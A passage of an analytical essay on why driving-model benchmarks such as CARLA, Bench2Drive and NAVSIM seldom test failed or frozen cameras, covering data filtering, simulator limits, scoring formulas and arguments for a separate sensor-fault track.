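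Developers of individual driving models occasionally add such a test. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) includes one with blank images because a reviewer suggested a safety assessment. The model's collision rate on nuScenes recordings rose twentyfold, from 0.09% to 1.83%, but even the higher rate makes a blind model look far safer than it would be on a road. One likely reason is that about 75% of nuScenes scenes show straight driving, according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), so a short plan to continue straight rarely hits anything.

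So failed cameras are not missing from research altogether. They are missing from the closed-loop suites that developers use to rank driving models.

### Testing where the agent trained

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually train and test an agent in the same game or simulator, so an opponent that always moved in training also always moves in the test. The evidence for this cause is strong. In MIT Technology Review's 2020 article *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, Gleave described the practice as typical, and Blüml and colleagues made the same criticism of standard benchmarks in 2025. Driving has a milder version of the problem. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* points out that models tested on Bench2Drive have already seen its towns in training.

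Researchers could fix this by also reporting a score on at least one altered version of each game. HackAtari already offers more than 224 variants, which run about as fast as the original games.

### Plenty of rain, few broken cameras

Possenti and colleagues found that driving datasets contain plenty of weather but few broken sensors. Research on lidar faults has the same imbalance, and they found little research of any kind on radar faults. A recording team can wait for rain, but it can't schedule a camera failure and will probably repair a broken camera before driving on. A benchmark made from those recordings will then include rain but no failed cameras.

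The imbalance no longer explains the omission very well, because faults are easy to add afterwards. *DRIVE-C* (2026) pairs ten ordinary driving clips with 600 degraded copies, covering 12 kinds of camera degradation at five severity levels. Benchmark designers could add black and frozen pictures in the same way, and both are simpler to make than artificial rain.

### Recordings and runs that testers discard

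NAVSIM v2 shows that data cleaning removes sensor problems. Before generating new pictures, Cao and colleagues removed scenes with "significant sensor failures (water droplets or flares)". Their examples don't include a dead camera, but a dead camera would be even less useful for building the 3D model used to generate the pictures.

NAVSIM's designers also filter out long stretches in which the car stands still or holds a constant speed, according to *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026). This concentrates the test on difficult moments, but testers need scenes with a stationary car to check for false freeze alarms.

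Testers may also discard runs. *WZPlanner* (2026), which tests driving through road works, reruns a route if the simulator or test software fails. CARLA's contest has a similar rule. This keeps such failures out of the scores, but a tester could discard a run in which images stopped reaching the agent, and so never see how it responded.

Designers could keep discarded recordings as a separate test set and publish the reason for each removal. The first stage of NAVSIM v2 uses the original images and needs no 3D model, so it could include the discarded recordings with wet lenses or glare.

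### Simulators with perfect sensors

Some simulators have no realistic sensors whose failure a test could simulate. Waymax and nuPlan, which test driving plans, leave out sensor noise, blind spots and delays, according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*. Habitat, the indoor simulator that Jiang and colleagues used, supplies idealised depth readings.

This explanation can't apply to CARLA, which generates camera pictures. The AVFI researchers were injecting sensor faults in it by 2019. Some simulators use neural networks to generate more realistic pictures, but *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes them as currently too resource-intensive for the many repeated runs its method needs.

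Simulator developers could offer blackouts and freezes as standard settings, and they should make the faults last. *NeuRIO* (2026) shows that this matters when simulated data are used for training. Its program learned to estimate the relative positions of robots in a simulator with persistent sensor faults, and its average position error was 14.1 centimetres. The error rose to 23.7 centimetres when the simulated faults were independent from frame to frame, and to 20.4 when the cameras never dropped out.

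### No agreed right answer

In an ordinary traffic scene, a benchmark can require the car to arrive without a collision. When a camera fails, the right response may be to stop, but common scores don't account for this. *Beyond Infraction Scores* describes the same problem for robots. If a gap is too narrow to pass through, a measure based on reaching the goal cannot distinguish a correct stop from a failure.

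CARLA's formula shows how badly this can go wrong. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by

1 / (1 + sum of penalties)

where hitting a pedestrian adds 1.0 to the sum and hitting another vehicle adds 0.7. Suppose a car's only forward camera fails halfway along a route:

- The car stops safely and stays there: 50 × 1 = 50.
- It drives on blind, hits a pedestrian and finishes: 100 / (1 + 1.0) = 50.
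- It drives on blind, hits another vehicle and finishes: 100 / (1 + 0.7) = 58.8.

The safe stop scores no higher than the run that hits a pedestrian, and lower than the one that hits a car. CARLA introduced this formula in March 2025 because the old one let entrants gain by ending runs early, but the new one also penalises stopping for a good reason.

This makes it plausible that designers leave out sensor faults because they can't score them, but CARLA's rules do not give a reason for the omission. Designers can solve the scoring problem by scoring runs with a fault separately, using a pass criterion and control runs like those in the example specification for a blacked-out front camera.

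### Too many combinations

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit alone allows almost 70,000 settings with two faults, so no suite can cover every combination. But this doesn't explain why a suite would contain no sensor faults at all. Testing one blackout and one freeze in each of Bench2Drive's 44 scene types would add 88 runs to the present 220, a 40% increase.

Such a short list will miss some thresholds. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows one scene, selected to illustrate a failure, in which a model's score falls from 94 with a clear image to 86 at a blur radius of 5 pixels. At a radius of 6, its planned path leaves the road. Still, the number of possible tests doesn't justify running none, and agreeing on a short common list would give designers a place to start.

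### Average scores

The CARLA leaderboard ranks entrants by their mean driving score over all routes. If one of Bench2Drive's 220 routes had a dead camera, driving that route perfectly would raise a model's average by at most 0.45 points (100/220). A developer could gain more from most other improvements.

Developers do respond to such incentives, as the contest entrants who stopped early showed. Averaging may also discourage designers from including faults, but this is less certain, since they can still add a test with little weight. Publishing results from the fault tests in a separate column, with a minimum standard, would give developers a reason to improve them.

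### Someone else's job

The split between the two ISO standards may lead each team of safety engineers to expect the other to test how a learned model drives with a failed camera. This cause is plausible but has the weakest support of all.

The closest evidence comes from studies that limited their own scope. Ceccarelli and Secci left missing images out of their tests of object detectors. Jiang and colleagues left faults in the robot's movement, such as slipping wheels, to future work so that their benchmark would not depend on one simulator. Both choices are reasonable, but the omitted faults stay untested unless someone else takes them on. In a company, a manager can prevent this by making one person responsible for testing each fault, including in a complete driving run, whichever standard covers its cause.

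### The case for leaving them out

Some faults are so rare that not every test suite needs to include them. A benchmark that compares ways of planning an overtake doesn't need dead cameras, and a fault that is both rare and harmless may not be worth testing anywhere. For cars in service, rarity is a weaker reason to leave a fault out. If a camera froze once in 10,000 hours of driving (a hypothetical rate), a fleet of 3,800 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would average almost four freezes a day. There is also little public data on which faults are rare.

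Others would leave failed sensors to hardware testing, which can show how often a camera fails and whether it reports the failure. A driving benchmark need not repeat that work, but hardware tests can't show what a learned agent does after the failure. With the scene camera black, for example, the robot-arm model GR00T succeeded almost twice as often as π0.5.

The objection that these tests take effort away from more common dangers is harder to answer. In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, snow reduced the accuracy of camera-only models more than lost frames or dead cameras did. Models that were more accurate on clean images also tended to perform better with faults, so improving ordinary accuracy may also help with faults. None of the recent smoke, glare and traffic-light incidents involved a reported sensor fault. A developer whose car still fails in smoke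 or low sun should fix that before testing for sensor faults, especially if the fault tests require expensive work with a real car.

An agent that performs well with working sensors may not perform even minimally without one of them. For example, the detector BEVFusion-MIT failed completely without lidar, which no test with working sensors would have revealed. In a simulator, 88 extra runs take little time from other work, although designing a fair pass criterion takes longer.

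There is a good argument against mixing the new tests into existing scores. When CARLA changed its penalty formula, it advised against comparing new results with old ones. Adding blackouts to an established average would also make new results incomparable with old ones, and a few such runs would barely affect the ranking. A separate fault track would keep the old scores comparable and show the blackout and freeze results beside them.
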